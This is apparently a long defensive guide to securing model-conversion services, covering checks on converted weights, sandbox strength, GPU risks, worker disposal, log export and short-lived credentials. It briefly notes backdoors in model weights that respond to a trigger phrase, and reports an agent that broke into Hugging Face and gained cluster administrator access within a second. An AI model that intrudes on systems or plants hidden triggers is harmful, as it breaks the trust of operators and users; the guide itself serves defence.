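How much this weakness matters depends on the attacker. Someone who publishes a hostile pickle could have published bad weights instead, so corrupting the conversion gains them little beyond some credibility. The bot's pull request describes the new file as equivalent to the original, so a company that had tested the original might switch to the converted version without testing it again. An attacker who controls a software package inside the converter can do far more harm, because they could alter the converted files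 of every honest author who uses the service.

The owner's review is unlikely to catch either attack. A person can't check 14 GB of numbers by reading them, and HiddenLayer found that owners widely accepted the bot's changes without dispute.

Repeating the conversion on a second machine and comparing the results would catch a fault or an intrusion that affected only one machine, because the tensors should match bit for bit when only the format changes. However, if both machines run the same software on the same file, the same hostile code will run on both and can write the same altered weights, which the comparison would miss.

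The second converter has to use different software, so that an attacker would have to defeat both converters in the same way. It could use the restricted loader, or a program that reads the pickle's instructions as data without executing them. But if the restricted loader can open the file, the operator should already be using it for the first conversion, and the models that most need a second conversion are the ones it cannot load.

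If the conversion changes only the file format, another check takes less work and doesn't run the pickle. Current PyTorch files store the numbers in separate blocks, outside the pickle's instructions. A checking program with no credentials could hash each block in the original and look for the same bytes in the converted file. Any changed number would produce a mismatch. The program should also check that the converter used every block exactly once, apart from known duplicates. Otherwise, an attacker could include a second, altered set of weights in the original and have the converter choose that one.

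Block hashes can't detect that two tensors of the same shape have been swapped, because all the bytes are still there. A swap would usually damage the model badly enough for a simple test to reveal it. Some legitimate models will fail the hash check, such as those that store a tensor's numbers in a different order from the one safetensors requires. Those would need the slower comparison.

None of this works for compression to lower precision, which changes nearly every number. The operator can only repeat the compression with independent software and compare the results. Rounding may differ between programs and types of processor, so the results may not match exactly even if neither was tampered with, and any tolerance the operator allows gives an attacker some room to hide changes. Running the original and compressed models on the same questions will expose obvious damage, but probably not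 a backdoor that responds only to a particular phrase.

A public service that only changes formats should use the restricted loader and compare block hashes, since both take little computation. Repeating every compression roughly doubles the computation, and is easier to justify for a model with millions of downloads than for one that a single customer will use.

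## How strong should the sandbox be, and when should it be destroyed?

A public service that opens strangers' pickle files should run each converter in its own small virtual machine, without a graphics processor, and destroy that machine after one job. A company that converts only models its staff have reviewed can reasonably use ordinary containers, which start faster and run on almost any server. The main difference between virtual machines and containers is how much of the host machine's software hostile code can attack.

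The most important part of that software is the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program uses system calls to have the kernel open a file, set aside memory or send data. Linux has over 300 different system calls, and a bug in the code behind any of them may let a program take control of the kernel and, through it, every other job on the node.

### Four levels of isolation

The lightest sandbox is a restricted process, an ordinary program that drops most of its permissions before it opens the untrusted file. On Linux, the operator usually adds a seccomp filter, which blocks all system calls except those on a list. The list can't be very short. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial program needs 15 different calls and a typical installation of Ubuntu Linux needs 224. A converter built on Python and PyTorch probably falls somewhere in between.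 Filtering still helps because it mostly removes rarely used calls, and the paper cites earlier research in which only 3% of the kernel bugs found were in frequently used code.

A restricted process starts as quickly as any other program, so most of the work is in maintaining its list of permitted system calls. If a new version of PyTorch makes a call that isn't on the list, conversions fail until someone adds it. An attacker who finds a bug in the kernel code that handles a permitted call can attack the host directly.

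A container gives its programs a private view of the machine and limits their memory and processor time. The programs still make system calls to the host's kernel, so a kernel bug can let them escape. In September 2026, someone published code that used such a bug to take full control of the host from inside a container, while Ubuntu 26.04 still had no patch, according to The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026). Attackers can also use old bugs. In June 2026, the US government warned that attackers were using a Linux flaw published four years earlier, according to iThome's *容器逃逸*, a Taiwanese news page on container escapes.

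The third level puts a second kernel between the program and the host. Google's gVisor does this with an ordinary program called the Sentry, which answers most system calls itself. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) found that the Sentry offered programs 211 kinds of system call while using only 55 kinds of call to the host. A seccomp filter blocks the Sentry from making any others. The 55 did not include the calls for opening files and network connections, which attackers often exploit, so a separate helper program opens files for the Sentry. An attacker who takes over the Sentry controls only a restricted process and needs another bug to reach the host.

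The fourth level is a small virtual machine, which has its own complete kernel. The processor keeps the machine's memory separate from the host's. Hostile code that takes over this kernel must still get past two pieces of host software: KVM, which is the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, and the virtual machine monitor, which is a program that supplies the virtual disk and network card.

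Firecracker is a monitor that AWS built for Lambda, its service for running customers' short programs. It has about 50,000 lines of code, while QEMU, the monitor that many other systems use, has more than 1.4 million. Firecracker runs in its own restricted process, where a filter permits only 24 system calls and 30 device commands.

Kata Containers is an open-source project that runs each container inside a virtual machine and lets operators keep using their container tools. Kata shares files between the host and the virtual machine, as *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) describes. Firecracker's designers left out file sharing and provided only a virtual disk, because file systems are large and complicated and sharing one would expose more of the host's kernel.

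### What each level costs

In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Moore and Zenla (2025) timed a complete container start on one eight-core server, with the container's software already on the machine. They also measured how fast each system could search for prime numbers, which tests pure calculation. They work for Edera, which sells a competing product, but their figures for the other systems are still useful because they were all measured on the same machine.

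| Level | Host software that hostile code can reach | Start-up time | Calculation speed (events per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The kernel, through the permitted calls | Not tested | Not tested |
| Container (Docker) | The kernel, usually through a longer list of calls | 0.57 seconds | 368 |
| Container with gVisor | The Sentry, then the kernel through a short list of calls | 0.68 seconds | 367 |
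| Small virtual machine (Kata) | The monitor, file sharing and KVM | 1.91 seconds | 367 |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | The monitor and KVM | 2.42 seconds | 184 |

Moore and Zenla's measurement of Firecracker's calculation speed is probably misleading. They think their setup did not use all four processors assigned to it, and Agache and colleagues found that Firecracker adds almost no processor overhead.

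Published start-up times also vary because researchers stop timing at different points. Agache and colleagues report that Firecracker reaches application code in under 125 milliseconds with a stripped-down kernel. Ubuntu's standard kernel took 900 milliseconds longer. *The Serverless Computing Survey* (2021) gives 50 to 500 milliseconds for both Firecracker and Kata, and notes that loading Python or other application software takes extra time.

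Firecracker's additional 1.9 seconds hardly matter for the 14 GB model from the previous section. Reading and writing the weights at 1 GB a second takes at least 28 seconds, so the job takes about 7% longer. With a 100 MB model, the start-up takes longer than the conversion, so the operator may want to start workers in advance.

gVisor's costs depend on what a program does. Young and colleagues found that opening and closing a file on the host took 518 microseconds under gVisor, 216 times as long as in an ordinary container. Reads of about 1 MB at a time were nearly as fast as in a container. This suits a converter, which reads a few very large files. The delay comes earlier, when Python loads its libraries from thousands of small files. If loading them meant opening 5,000 files, gVisor would add about 2.6 seconds. Young and colleagues found that keeping the libraries in the Sentry's own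 memory made loading 40% to 70% faster, though this uses more memory.

These tests are from 2019, and gVisor has since become faster at intercepting system calls, using a method described in its *Releasing Systrap* (2023). Moore and Zenla tested gVisor with this method, and their web-server test still took 220 milliseconds, compared with 15 in Docker. gVisor and Kata were also much slower than Docker at compiling the Linux kernel, which involves many small file operations. An operator should therefore time a real conversion rather than rely on a general benchmark.

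Firecracker had slow disk access in 2020. It managed about 13,000 small random reads a second, or 52 MB a second, on hardware capable of more than 340,000 reads a second. At Firecracker's speed, reading the example model would take four and a half minutes. A converter usually reads large blocks in order, which should be much faster. Firecracker's developers also expected to remove the limit. Memory is a smaller concern, since Firecracker itself used only about 3 MB for each virtual machine.

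For some operators, hardware is the larger obstacle. Firecracker and Kata need processor features that many rented cloud machines don't offer, because those machines are already virtual. Moore and Zenla put the price of renting a whole physical server from AWS at over $4 an hour. A busy service can spread that cost across many jobs, but a small one may find gVisor cheaper.

### Can code still escape from a virtual machine?

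A virtual machine is a much better barrier than a container, but code has escaped from a virtual machine. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (October 2026) reported an attack on the live service of Vercel, a cloud hosting company that runs customers' code in Firecracker virtual machines. A researcher sent specially made network packets from inside a virtual machine, and each could return about 32 bytes of the host's memory. On the researcher's own machines, two packets crashed the host, and the same flaw gave the researcher full control of it.

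Vercel had invited researchers to attack the service, and said that nobody had shown they could read a customer's files or secrets. The flaw was in the networking code of the host's Linux kernel, which handles packets after they leave the virtual machine, and not in Firecracker. According to OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026), the kernel's developers merged a fix that they described as partial, and in November the researcher's company published a technique that uses the flaw to escape from Firecracker.

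This attack needed a network connection, and the converter in the previous section has none. If the operator gives the converter's virtual machine no network card, hostile code inside it cannot send such packets. A firewall on the host might not have stopped the attack, because the host's kernel may process a packet before the firewall discards it.

Sandbox software also has bugs. In August 2026, NVIDIA fixed an escape from its OpenShell sandbox with a severity of 9.9 out of 10, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026). Operators need to update the sandbox and the host as promptly as they update the converter.

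An operator whose servers support virtual machines should use them for strangers' files. gVisor is a good second choice, since it is far better than an ordinary container and the gap between it and a virtual machine is smaller. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation as weaker than that of Kata, which runs containers inside virtual machines, because gVisor relies on the host's operating system. It also notes that some programs will not run under gVisor because it lacks certain system calls. Kata relies on the host's kernel too, for KVM, but exposes less of it.

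### Graphics processors

A graphics processor, or GPU, trains and runs large models much faster than an ordinary processor because it performs many calculations at once. But GPU access weakens every kind of sandbox described above. Programs use a GPU through a driver, a large piece of software that runs partly inside the host's kernel. A container with GPU access can send commands to the driver, and a bug in the driver can let code in the container take over the host.

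GPU drivers have many bugs. On September 30, 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 98 flaws in its GPU driver and rated 63 of them high severity, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). The same bulletin included at least one critical flaw in NVIDIA's software for dividing one GPU among several virtual machines.

NHN Cloud, a large South Korean cloud provider, announced on December 6, 2026 that intruders had exploited flaws in NVIDIA drivers to break into containers and a hypervisor, the software that separates customers' virtual machines. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) reports that the intruders installed malware. NHN Cloud has not said which flaws they used or confirmed that they took personal data.

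gVisor reduces this risk less than it reduces others, because it passes GPU commands on to the host's driver. Firecracker's developers removed GPU support altogether. Other monitors can assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine, which then runs the driver in its own kernel. A driver bug gives an attacker control of that kernel but not the host's. This is the safest common arrangement for a job that needs a GPU, though it prevents several small jobs from sharing an expensive card.

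Containers with GPU access usually depend on the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs on the host with high privileges and prepares the GPU for each container as it starts. In September 2024 NVIDIA patched a flaw that let a malicious container escape, but iThome reports that the first patch was incomplete. According to an alert from the UAE Cyber Security Council, a specially built container image could exploit the remaining flaw to access the host's files under the toolkit's default settings, by changing something after the toolkit checked it but before the toolkit used it. Version 1.17.4 fixed this in early 2025.

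Researchers disclosed two more flaws in the toolkit in July 2025, and version 1.17.8 fixed both. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes the worse one, which had a severity score of 9.0 and gave a malicious container full control of the host. The other also arose while the toolkit was preparing a container for use, when a program it ran on the host followed misleading file links in the container's image, according to Openwall (2025), a security mailing-list host.

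All four flaws required the attacker to supply or alter the container image. A conversion service that builds its own images and accepts only model files from customers would not normally have allowed this. A training platform that runs customers' images would have, so it has more reason to give each customer a separate virtual machine.

Data can also stay in a GPU's memory after a job. *LeftoverLocals* (January 2024) describes a test of local memory, a small, fast area that programs use for intermediate results. One program filled local memory with known values, and another repeatedly read it without writing to it first. On vulnerable GPUs, the second program could read the first one's values, even when the programs belonged to different users. The attacker needed only the ability to run ordinary GPU programs, and the researchers used the leak to read a language model's responses to another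 user.

The leak affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, and the manufacturers have fixed or mitigated it on at least some models. The researchers did not find it on NVIDIA's GPUs, which most large model-processing services use, although earlier studies found similar leaks on them. An operator can avoid depending on these fixes by assigning each GPU to one job at a time and clearing its memory before the next customer's job.

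Clearing memory doesn't prevent attacks on the hardware. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that researchers gained full control of a host by rapidly accessing a GPU's memory until nearby bits changed, despite the card's error correction. They demonstrated this on a workstation card, so data-centre cards with other types of memory may not be vulnerable.

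### Conversions that need no GPU

The simplest protection is to leave the GPU out of the sandbox, and most conversions can run without one. Converting a pickle file to safetensors only copies numbers. Converting 32-bit numbers to 16-bit, or rounding weights to eight or four bits with a fixed rule, needs a simple calculation for each number. A CPU can do all of this at a tolerable speed, often limited by the disk.

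Some compression methods run the model on sample text to find which weights matter most. This is very slow for a large model without a GPU. Fine-tuning usually needs a GPU too.

An operator can still keep code hidden in the pickle from running on a machine with GPU access by dividing such a job in two. A virtual machine without a GPU first converts the pickle to safetensors. After the checks described in the previous section, a second machine with a GPU opens only the safetensors file and compresses the model. This division doesn't help if the model needs its author's Python code to run, because the second machine would have to run that code. A service can refuse such models, or give each one a whole GPU in a separate virtual machine.

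### Sandbox settings

A careless setting can make a strong sandbox ineffective. The values below would suit the example conversion, which reads two files totaling 14 GB and writes about the same amount.

| Setting | Value for the example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| User account | An ordinary account with no way to gain administrator rights | Using administrator rights to attack the kernel or change the sandbox |
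| Converter's software | Read-only | Altering the libraries or installing programs |
| Input | A read-only virtual disk holding only this model | Changing the original or reading other customers' models |
| Output | An empty disk of 16 GB | Filling the host's storage |
| Host folders and control sockets | None | Reading the host's files or giving commands to its services |
| Memory | 24 GB | Slowing or crashing neighbouring jobs |
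| Processes | A few hundred | Starting so many programs that the host stops responding |
| Time | 10 minutes | Using the machine indefinitely, for example to mine cryptocurrency |
| Devices | No GPU or network card | Attacking their drivers or the host's networking code |

The account a job runs under matters most in an ordinary container, because many escapes depend on the permissions of root, the Linux administrator account. Inside a virtual machine, root controls only that machine's kernel, but using an ordinary account still forces an attacker to find one more bug.

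Operators often share a host folder with a container to pass files in and out easily. Even if the folder holds nothing secret, an attacker may be able to misuse this connection to the host. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) reports flaws that let guest code reach host files and sockets outside the shared folder. Docker fixed them in version 0.42.0, and there are no known attacks. Copying the input to a virtual disk avoids the shared folder but takes about 14 seconds longer for this model.

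Control sockets, which let programs send commands to services on the same machine, need particular care. The service that starts containers has one, and any program that can use it can start another container with full access to the host. Some build tools request this socket, so operators may grant it without realising how much access it gives.

The host has to enforce the limits, since hostile code could turn off any that the sandbox set for itself. Agache and colleagues set disk and network limits outside the virtual machine for this reason. They also turn off hyper-threading, a processor feature that lets two programs share one core, because one program may be able to infer the other's data from small timing differences. This reduces how much work each server can do, so a company that runs only its own models may leave it on.

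Limits that are too tight will stop legitimate jobs. An operator can run a few hundred ordinary conversions, record how much memory, disk space and time they use, and set limits somewhat above the highest values. Scaling the limits with input size also helps, because a limit high enough for a 100 GB model lets a malicious 100 MB file use far more resources than a legitimate file of that size would need.

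Copy Fail is a Linux kernel flaw from 2026 in a feature that lets programs use the kernel's encryption code. Blocking that feature with seccomp stops the attack. In *Not affected by Copy Fail*, E2B, which sells sandboxes based on virtual machines, advises container operators to block it even after patching, because hardly any legitimate program uses it.

### What disposal removes

Destroying a worker removes everything an attacker changed inside it, including altered libraries and programs still running in memory. This would have defeated the method HiddenLayer tested for carrying an attack from one job to the next, and it forces an attacker to break in again for every job.

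The operator should delete the whole virtual machine or container, with its disks, and build the next one from a read-only image. If the operator only restarts the converter program, the next run will use the same disk. Deleting only the files that a job is known to have created could miss others created by hostile code.

Anything that several jobs share can survive when a worker is destroyed. The most common example is a cache of downloaded models, Python packages or compiled programs, which a service may keep on disk so that later jobs don't have to fetch or build them again. A job that can write to the cache can leave a hostile file there for the next one. The Transformers flaw that saved a stranger's Python code to disk before asking for permission would be harmless if the operator destroyed the cache with the worker.

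Operators can still use a cache. The fetcher can fill it, and the converter can have read-only access to the single model it needs. The fetcher should store each download under the hash of its contents and check the hash again before a job uses the file. Compiled programs are harder to check because each build may differ slightly, so it is safer to build them once with the worker's image.

The image store needs the same protection, because an intruder who can alter it controls every later job. Wiz's researchers could have altered the one at SAP. A worker should never have permission to write to the store, and the platform should start each image by its hash, not by a name such as "latest" that can be reassigned to a different image.

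Containers also share the kernel's page cache, which holds copies of recently used files in memory. E2B warns that Copy Fail may have let one customer's container write into another's part of this cache. Read-only settings on the files would not have prevented that, and deleting the container would not necessarily have removed the change. A virtual machine has its own page cache, which disappears when the machine is destroyed.

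The output folder has to survive, because it holds the converted model, so everything in it remains untrusted until the publisher has checked it.

Destroying the sandbox does not remove an attacker who has already escaped to the host or moved from there to other nodes, as the intruder did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so the nodes should be temporary as well. AWS updates the servers behind Lambda by shutting them down and starting replacements from a new image. Agache and colleagues chose this method because keeping software consistent across many long-lived servers had proved extremely difficult, but it also removes most of what an intruder might have left on the old servers. Replacing a node every day or week adds far less overhead than replacing it after every job.

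### Reused and pre-started workers

Lambda keeps a virtual machine for up to 12 hours and reuses it across requests, but only for the same customer's program. Agache and colleagues illustrate this with a program that keeps a running count of its requests. Reuse is reasonable there because the customer wrote the program and would only be attacking their own later requests.

The same rule is less safe for model conversion. One customer may submit models from twenty strangers, and malicious code in one could steal or corrupt the next. A worker that has opened an untrusted file should therefore not open another, even for the same customer. A batch of files from a single author might be an exception, since that author could have tampered with all of them anyway.

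An operator can avoid most of the delay by starting workers before jobs arrive. Each worker starts its virtual machine, loads Python and PyTorch, and waits. When a job arrives, the platform only has to attach the input disk and run the conversion. It then destroys the worker as usual.

The average number of workers that must be starting or waiting is the rate at which jobs arrive multiplied by the time a worker takes to get ready. Agache and colleagues give the example of Firecracker, which starts in 125 milliseconds and so needs one spare machine for every eight new machines a second. If a converter takes 12 seconds to start and load its libraries, and a job arrives every five seconds, the operator needs two or three spares on average, and more for busy periods. Spare workers use memory while they wait, and memory accounts for roughly 40% of the cost of a typical server.

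Pre-started workers can undermine disposal. A bug in the pool manager could return a used worker to the pool, and nobody might notice because conversions would still succeed. The platform can prevent this by giving each worker a single-use number. Waiting workers should also hold no credentials or customer data, so that an assignment error exposes nothing. A worker that waits for days misses security updates, so it needs an expiry time even if it never receives a job.

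### Getting the logs out

A worker has to send its records elsewhere while the job runs, because they disappear with the worker and an investigator may need them weeks later. If it waited until the end, it might crash before sending any.

The converter has no network connection, so it needs another way to send its records. A virtual machine can write to a simple virtual serial port, which carries text to a program on the host. That program should accept only text up to a fixed size, add its own timestamp and job number, and forward the result to storage that workers cannot change. It should never interpret the text as commands, because hostile code can write anything to the port, including false records.

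The host should keep records that don't rely on what the worker reports. Moore and Zenla's system measures processor use, memory use and network traffic from outside each virtual machine. A program inside the machine also sends events out, and if somebody disables that program, the host treats the machine as unresponsive and removes it. For a conversion, the host can record the hashes of the image and the input, the start and finish times, the peak memory use and whether the job hit a limit. Investigators can compare these short records across many workers.

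The platform should confirm that storage has received the last records before it deletes the worker. This wait needs a time limit, because hostile code could otherwise keep the worker alive by sending endless logs. A minute is usually enough. If the host detects something suspicious, the operator may prefer to pause the virtual machine and keep a copy of its disk and memory for investigators. That copy contains the customer's model and possibly working malware, so it needs restricted access and a deletion date.

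## How narrow and how short-lived should a job's credentials be?

Each step of a job should get a credential that covers one input or one output and expires soon after the step is due to finish. For the example model, that means a lifetime of about 15 minutes. An operator who can apply only one of these limits should usually choose the narrow scope, because an attacker inside a worker can use a credential within seconds of finding it.

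The converter has no credentials, so this question applies to the fetcher, the publisher and the central program that starts them. Many operators store a permanent token where these programs can read it. The alternative is workload identity, in which the platform certifies a job's identity and the job exchanges that identity for temporary credentials. The job needs no stored password because the platform started it and can identify it.

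### From identity to credential

Suppose the fetcher has to save the 14 GB model in an AWS storage bucket, and the service runs on Kubernetes, which manages clusters of containers. The exchange has five steps.

1. Kubernetes starts the fetcher and gives it a short signed statement. This names the issuer (the cluster), the subject (the fetcher), the intended recipient (AWS's token service) and an expiry time.
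2. The fetcher sends the statement to the token service and asks for a particular role.
3. The token service checks the signature with the cluster's public key. A valid signature means that the cluster issued the statement and nobody has altered it.
4. The token service compares the issuer, subject and recipient with the rules that the operator attached to the role. It refuses if any of them differs or if the statement has expired.
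5. The token service returns temporary credentials, which the storage bucket accepts until they expire.

One role usually serves many jobs, so it tends to permit more than any single job needs. AWS lets a request for temporary credentials include a session policy, which is a list of permissions for that one set of credentials. The credentials permit only what the role and the session policy both allow. For example, if the role covers every job's input folder, a session policy can limit job 4182's credentials to that job's folder.

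Whoever makes the request chooses whether to include a session policy, so a compromised fetcher could omit it and receive the role's full permissions. The central program should therefore carry out the exchange itself and give the fetcher only the narrowed credentials.

The statement names a recipient because a job may have to show statements to several services. Kubernetes' *Bound Service Account Tokens* (2019) explains that any service that received one of the platform's older tokens, which named no recipient and never expired, could pose as the job to every other service. The newer tokens name their recipients, last an hour by default and can be tied to one pod (a group of containers that run together). If a token names two recipients, each can still use it to impersonate the job to the other, so a separate token for each service is safer.

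Kubernetes rejects a token tied to a pod once the pod is gone, which suits disposable workers. However, an outside service that checks only the token's signature and dates will accept it until it expires.

Careless rules about the subject can accept the wrong job. PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, lets developers publish from GitHub without a permanent token. It checks both the repository's name and the numeric ID of the account that owns it, according to PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details*. Without the ID check, a stranger could register the name of a deleted account and publish in its place. Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, warns other package stores that checking only the issuer, subject and recipient is not enough for many identity providers. A conversion service that issues its own statements should include the customer's number in each one. Otherwise, a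 job for one customer might obtain a token for another customer's repository.

Operators with several clouds or clusters can use SPIFFE, an open standard that gives every workload a name in a common format and a signed document to prove it. The recipient still has to make the same checks.

### What the fetcher and publisher may do

For the example job, the operator could write the permissions like this.

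| | Fetcher | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| May read | One Hugging Face repository | The converted files in job 4182's output folder |
| May write | Job 4182's input folder | One Hugging Face repository, ideally only by proposing a change |
| May not | Open other jobs' folders, delete stored files or change any repository | Open the original model, change stored files or alter the repository's settings |
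| May request more credentials | No | No |
| Expires after | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |

For a private model, a Hugging Face customer can create a fine-grained token that reads only that model, but the token works until somebody revokes it. An ordinary read token opens every repository the customer can read, including those of any organization they belong to, as Hugging Face's *User access tokens* explains.

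Hugging Face also offers a short-lived read token, but it covers only gated models, which are public models whose owners control who can download them. It covers every gated model the account can open, and no private models.

The central program can fill this gap by keeping the customer's fine-grained token and using it to request a read-only storage token for the fetcher. Storage tokens expire, and Hugging Face's storage system requires a different one for each repository and branch, according to Hugging Face's *Authentication and Authorization*. Giving the fetcher only the storage token protects the permanent token if the fetcher is compromised, but the central program then holds permanent tokens for many customers.

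Hugging Face made publishing easier in June 2026 by introducing an exchange like the one described above (*Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026). A repository's owner lists which issuer and which jobs may publish there. A matching job gets a token that can write only to that repository and expires after 60 minutes. The job's statement must match every listed value exactly, and Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* recommends naming the exact branch and workflow as well as the code repository.

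This token is still broader than the publisher needs, because it can change files directly instead of only proposing changes. It also requires the owner to set up each repository in advance. That suits customers who publish to their own accounts, but it would not have worked for the conversion bot, whose token had to work on repositories whose owners had never asked for a conversion.

A converted model often needs a repository that doesn't exist yet. An application that customers sign in to can therefore ask for permission only to create repositories and to use the ones it has created. Hugging Face lists this as a separate scope from the one that lets an application change all of a user's personal repositories. If the token leaks, the thief can alter the customer's earlier conversions but not the rest of the account.

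An operator can also enforce a limit that the provider doesn't offer. Tailscale, a networking company that sells such a product, describes a credential-injecting proxy, a small, well-protected program that receives the job's request without a credential, adds the credential and forwards the request. If the proxy also inspects requests, it can block everything except proposed changes to the repository that the customer named. The job never receives the credential, so hostile code in the job can't copy it. But the proxy holds every credential, so it needs at least as much protection as the central program.

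### Scope and lifetime

Multiplying the number of repositories a token can access by its lifetime gives a misleading measure of danger, because it assumes that every minute is equally useful to an attacker. Suppose one token works for a year on 40,000 repositories and another works for 15 minutes on one. A year contains 35,040 periods of 15 minutes, so by this measure the narrower scope and the shorter lifetime reduce exposure by similar factors, and the first token is about 1.4 billion times as dangerous as the second.

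The table separates the limits on scope and lifetime by showing which repositories an attacker could change with a token stolen from a running job or found in an old log.

| Token | Attacker acts within a second of the token's issue | Attacker finds the token a week later |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 repositories, one year | Any of the 40,000 | Any of the 40,000 |
| 40,000 repositories, 15 minutes | Any of the 40,000 | None |
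| One repository, one year | That one | That one |
| One repository, 15 minutes | That one | None |

Against the fast attacker, the narrow scope protects 39,999 repositories, while the shorter lifetime barely helps. To alter all 40,000 repositories within the 15-minute lifetime, the attacker would have to change about 44 a second, which the host's rate limits might prevent. But they could start with the most popular models and do most of the damage in the first minute.

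The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 gained administrator access to two clusters within one second, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, a commentator's analysis of the intrusion.

A short lifetime helps most with credentials that leak unnoticed, such as into logs, backups or public code. Owners are slow to cancel these. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, reports 28.6 million new ones in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). It also retested credentials that it had confirmed as working in earlier years.

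| Year GitGuardian found the credential | Share still working in the 2026 report |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

GitGuardian found that nearly 70% of the credentials in the 2022 group still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Owners cancelled fewer than one in ten of the remaining credentials between those dates. Owners who react at all usually seem to do so in the first year.

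These figures cover only credentials that GitGuardian can test, and some of those still valid may be keys that nobody bothered to cancel because the project was abandoned. Even so, an operator shouldn't assume that somebody will notice a leaked token and revoke it, and an expiry time disables the token even if nobody does.

### How short is practical?

Many services now issue credentials that last an hour or less, though some allow much longer lifetimes. Hugging Face has a token exchange for companies on its Enterprise plan, in which a company's server obtains tokens on behalf of its employees. OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* describes a similar exchange for programs that call OpenAI's models.

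| Credential | Default lifetime | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI publishing token | 15 minutes | Fixed |
| AWS temporary credentials | 1 hour | From 15 minutes up to a maximum that the operator sets for the role, between 1 and 12 hours |
| Kubernetes token | 1 hour | At least 10 minutes |
| Hugging Face publishing token | 1 hour | Fixed |
| OpenAI access token | Up to 1 hour | At most 1 hour |
| Hugging Face token for an employee | 8 hours | Up to 30 days |
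| Hugging Face user access token | Until revoked | None |

The operator should base a credential's lifetime on how long the step takes. At 100 MB a second, the fetcher downloads 14 GB in 140 seconds, so a 15-minute token leaves plenty of time for retries. If the connection slows to less than about 16 MB a second, the token will expire before the download finishes and later requests will fail. The central program can then issue a new token and let the fetcher continue from where it stopped. A fine-tuning run may last for days, so its credentials need regular renewal.

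The central program should also request each token as late as possible. A Hugging Face publishing token's 60 minutes start at the exchange, so the program should wait until the publisher's checks have finished before making it. If the checks fail, it doesn't need to request a token.

Cutting the token's lifetime from 15 minutes to five would add little safety. An attacker inside the fetcher could still use the token immediately, and small differences between two machines' clocks would start to cause the token to be refused.

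### The metadata service

Limiting a token to 15 minutes achieves little if the attacker can get another when it expires. The easiest source is often the cloud machine's metadata service, which will keep supplying the machine's own credentials to hostile code for as long as that code runs there.

In a cluster, these credentials usually belong to the node and may permit much more than the job's own. For example, according to trackr.live, AWS's Kubernetes service accepts a node's cloud credentials as proof that the caller is that node.

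The host should therefore block the metadata service's address for the fetcher and publisher, which have network access. On AWS, operators can also limit the service's replies to one network hop, which normally keeps them from reaching a container unless it shares the host's network. Older programs that get their credentials from the metadata service will fail with access errors until someone moves them to workload identity.

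Blocking the address doesn't help once an attacker has escaped from the container, because the node's own software has to reach that address. The node's role should therefore permit only what the node needs, such as downloading container images, and should have no access to customers' models.

### Permission to request new tokens

Some programs have to create tokens for others. In Kubernetes, the software on each node requests a token for every pod that needs one. A program with this permission can choose the token's recipient and ask for a longer lifetime, so the limits on existing tokens don't restrict it much. Similarly, any GitHub workflow with permission to request identity statements can request one addressed to any recipient, according to PyPI's *Security model*.

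In Hugging Face's token exchange for companies, the company's server proves its identity with a permanent secret, and anyone who has that secret can issue eight-hour tokens for any employee. A thief would therefore gain far more from the secret than from one of the tokens. Hugging Face does limit the tokens to the company's own repositories and record every exchange in the company's audit log.

The main defence is to give this permission only to the central program, never to a job. A job can't use credentials from AWS's exchange to call two of the functions that issue further credentials, but it can still use them to take on another role if the operator's rules allow it, so the operator should remove that permission too. Kubernetes administrators can also set a maximum lifetime for all new tokens.

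Kubernetes lets a node request tokens only for pods running on it, and each token must be tied to its pod. Since version 1.33, the tokens' recipients are also restricted by default to those that the node's pods already use or that an administrator has approved. trackr.live points out that this does little to protect the cluster's control server, because nearly every pod has a token addressed to it.

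An intruder who controls a node can obtain the tokens of every job there, and the operator can't prevent this without stopping the node from starting jobs. This is another reason to run the publisher on separate nodes. The central program needs the same protection.

### Stolen signing keys

The exchange depends on the private key the platform uses to sign its statements. Someone who steals the key can write a validly signed statement for any job, with any recipient and expiry time. Naming a recipient on each token doesn't help, because the thief can write in the right one. The thief also signs these statements without contacting the platform, so the platform has no record of issuing them.

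Encrypting the disk where the key is stored won't stop this kind of theft. trackr.live notes that Kubernetes decrypts a stored key for anyone with permission to read it, including a cluster administrator. A better defence is a cloud key service or a hardware module that signs statements on request and never releases the key.

An intruder who can't copy the key can still have false statements signed for as long as they control a program that is allowed to request signatures. To prevent this, the operator can put a small signing program in front of the key service. The signing program rejects requests with unknown subjects, unexpected recipients or long lifetimes, and keeps its own log. But every new token then requires a call to the key service, so each exchange is slower and no new tokens can be issued while the key service is down.

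Services that check statements can also refuse any with a stated lifetime of more than an hour. This gives little protection against a thief who still has the key, because the thief can write a new statement whenever the last one expires.

Replacing a stolen signing key does not take effect everywhere at once, because many services keep a copy of the platform's public key and refresh it only every few hours. Until they refresh it, they go on accepting statements signed with the stolen key. An operator should know in advance how often each service refreshes its copy and how to force a refresh, so that investigators don't have to find this out during an intrusion.

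### Temporary tokens with broad roles

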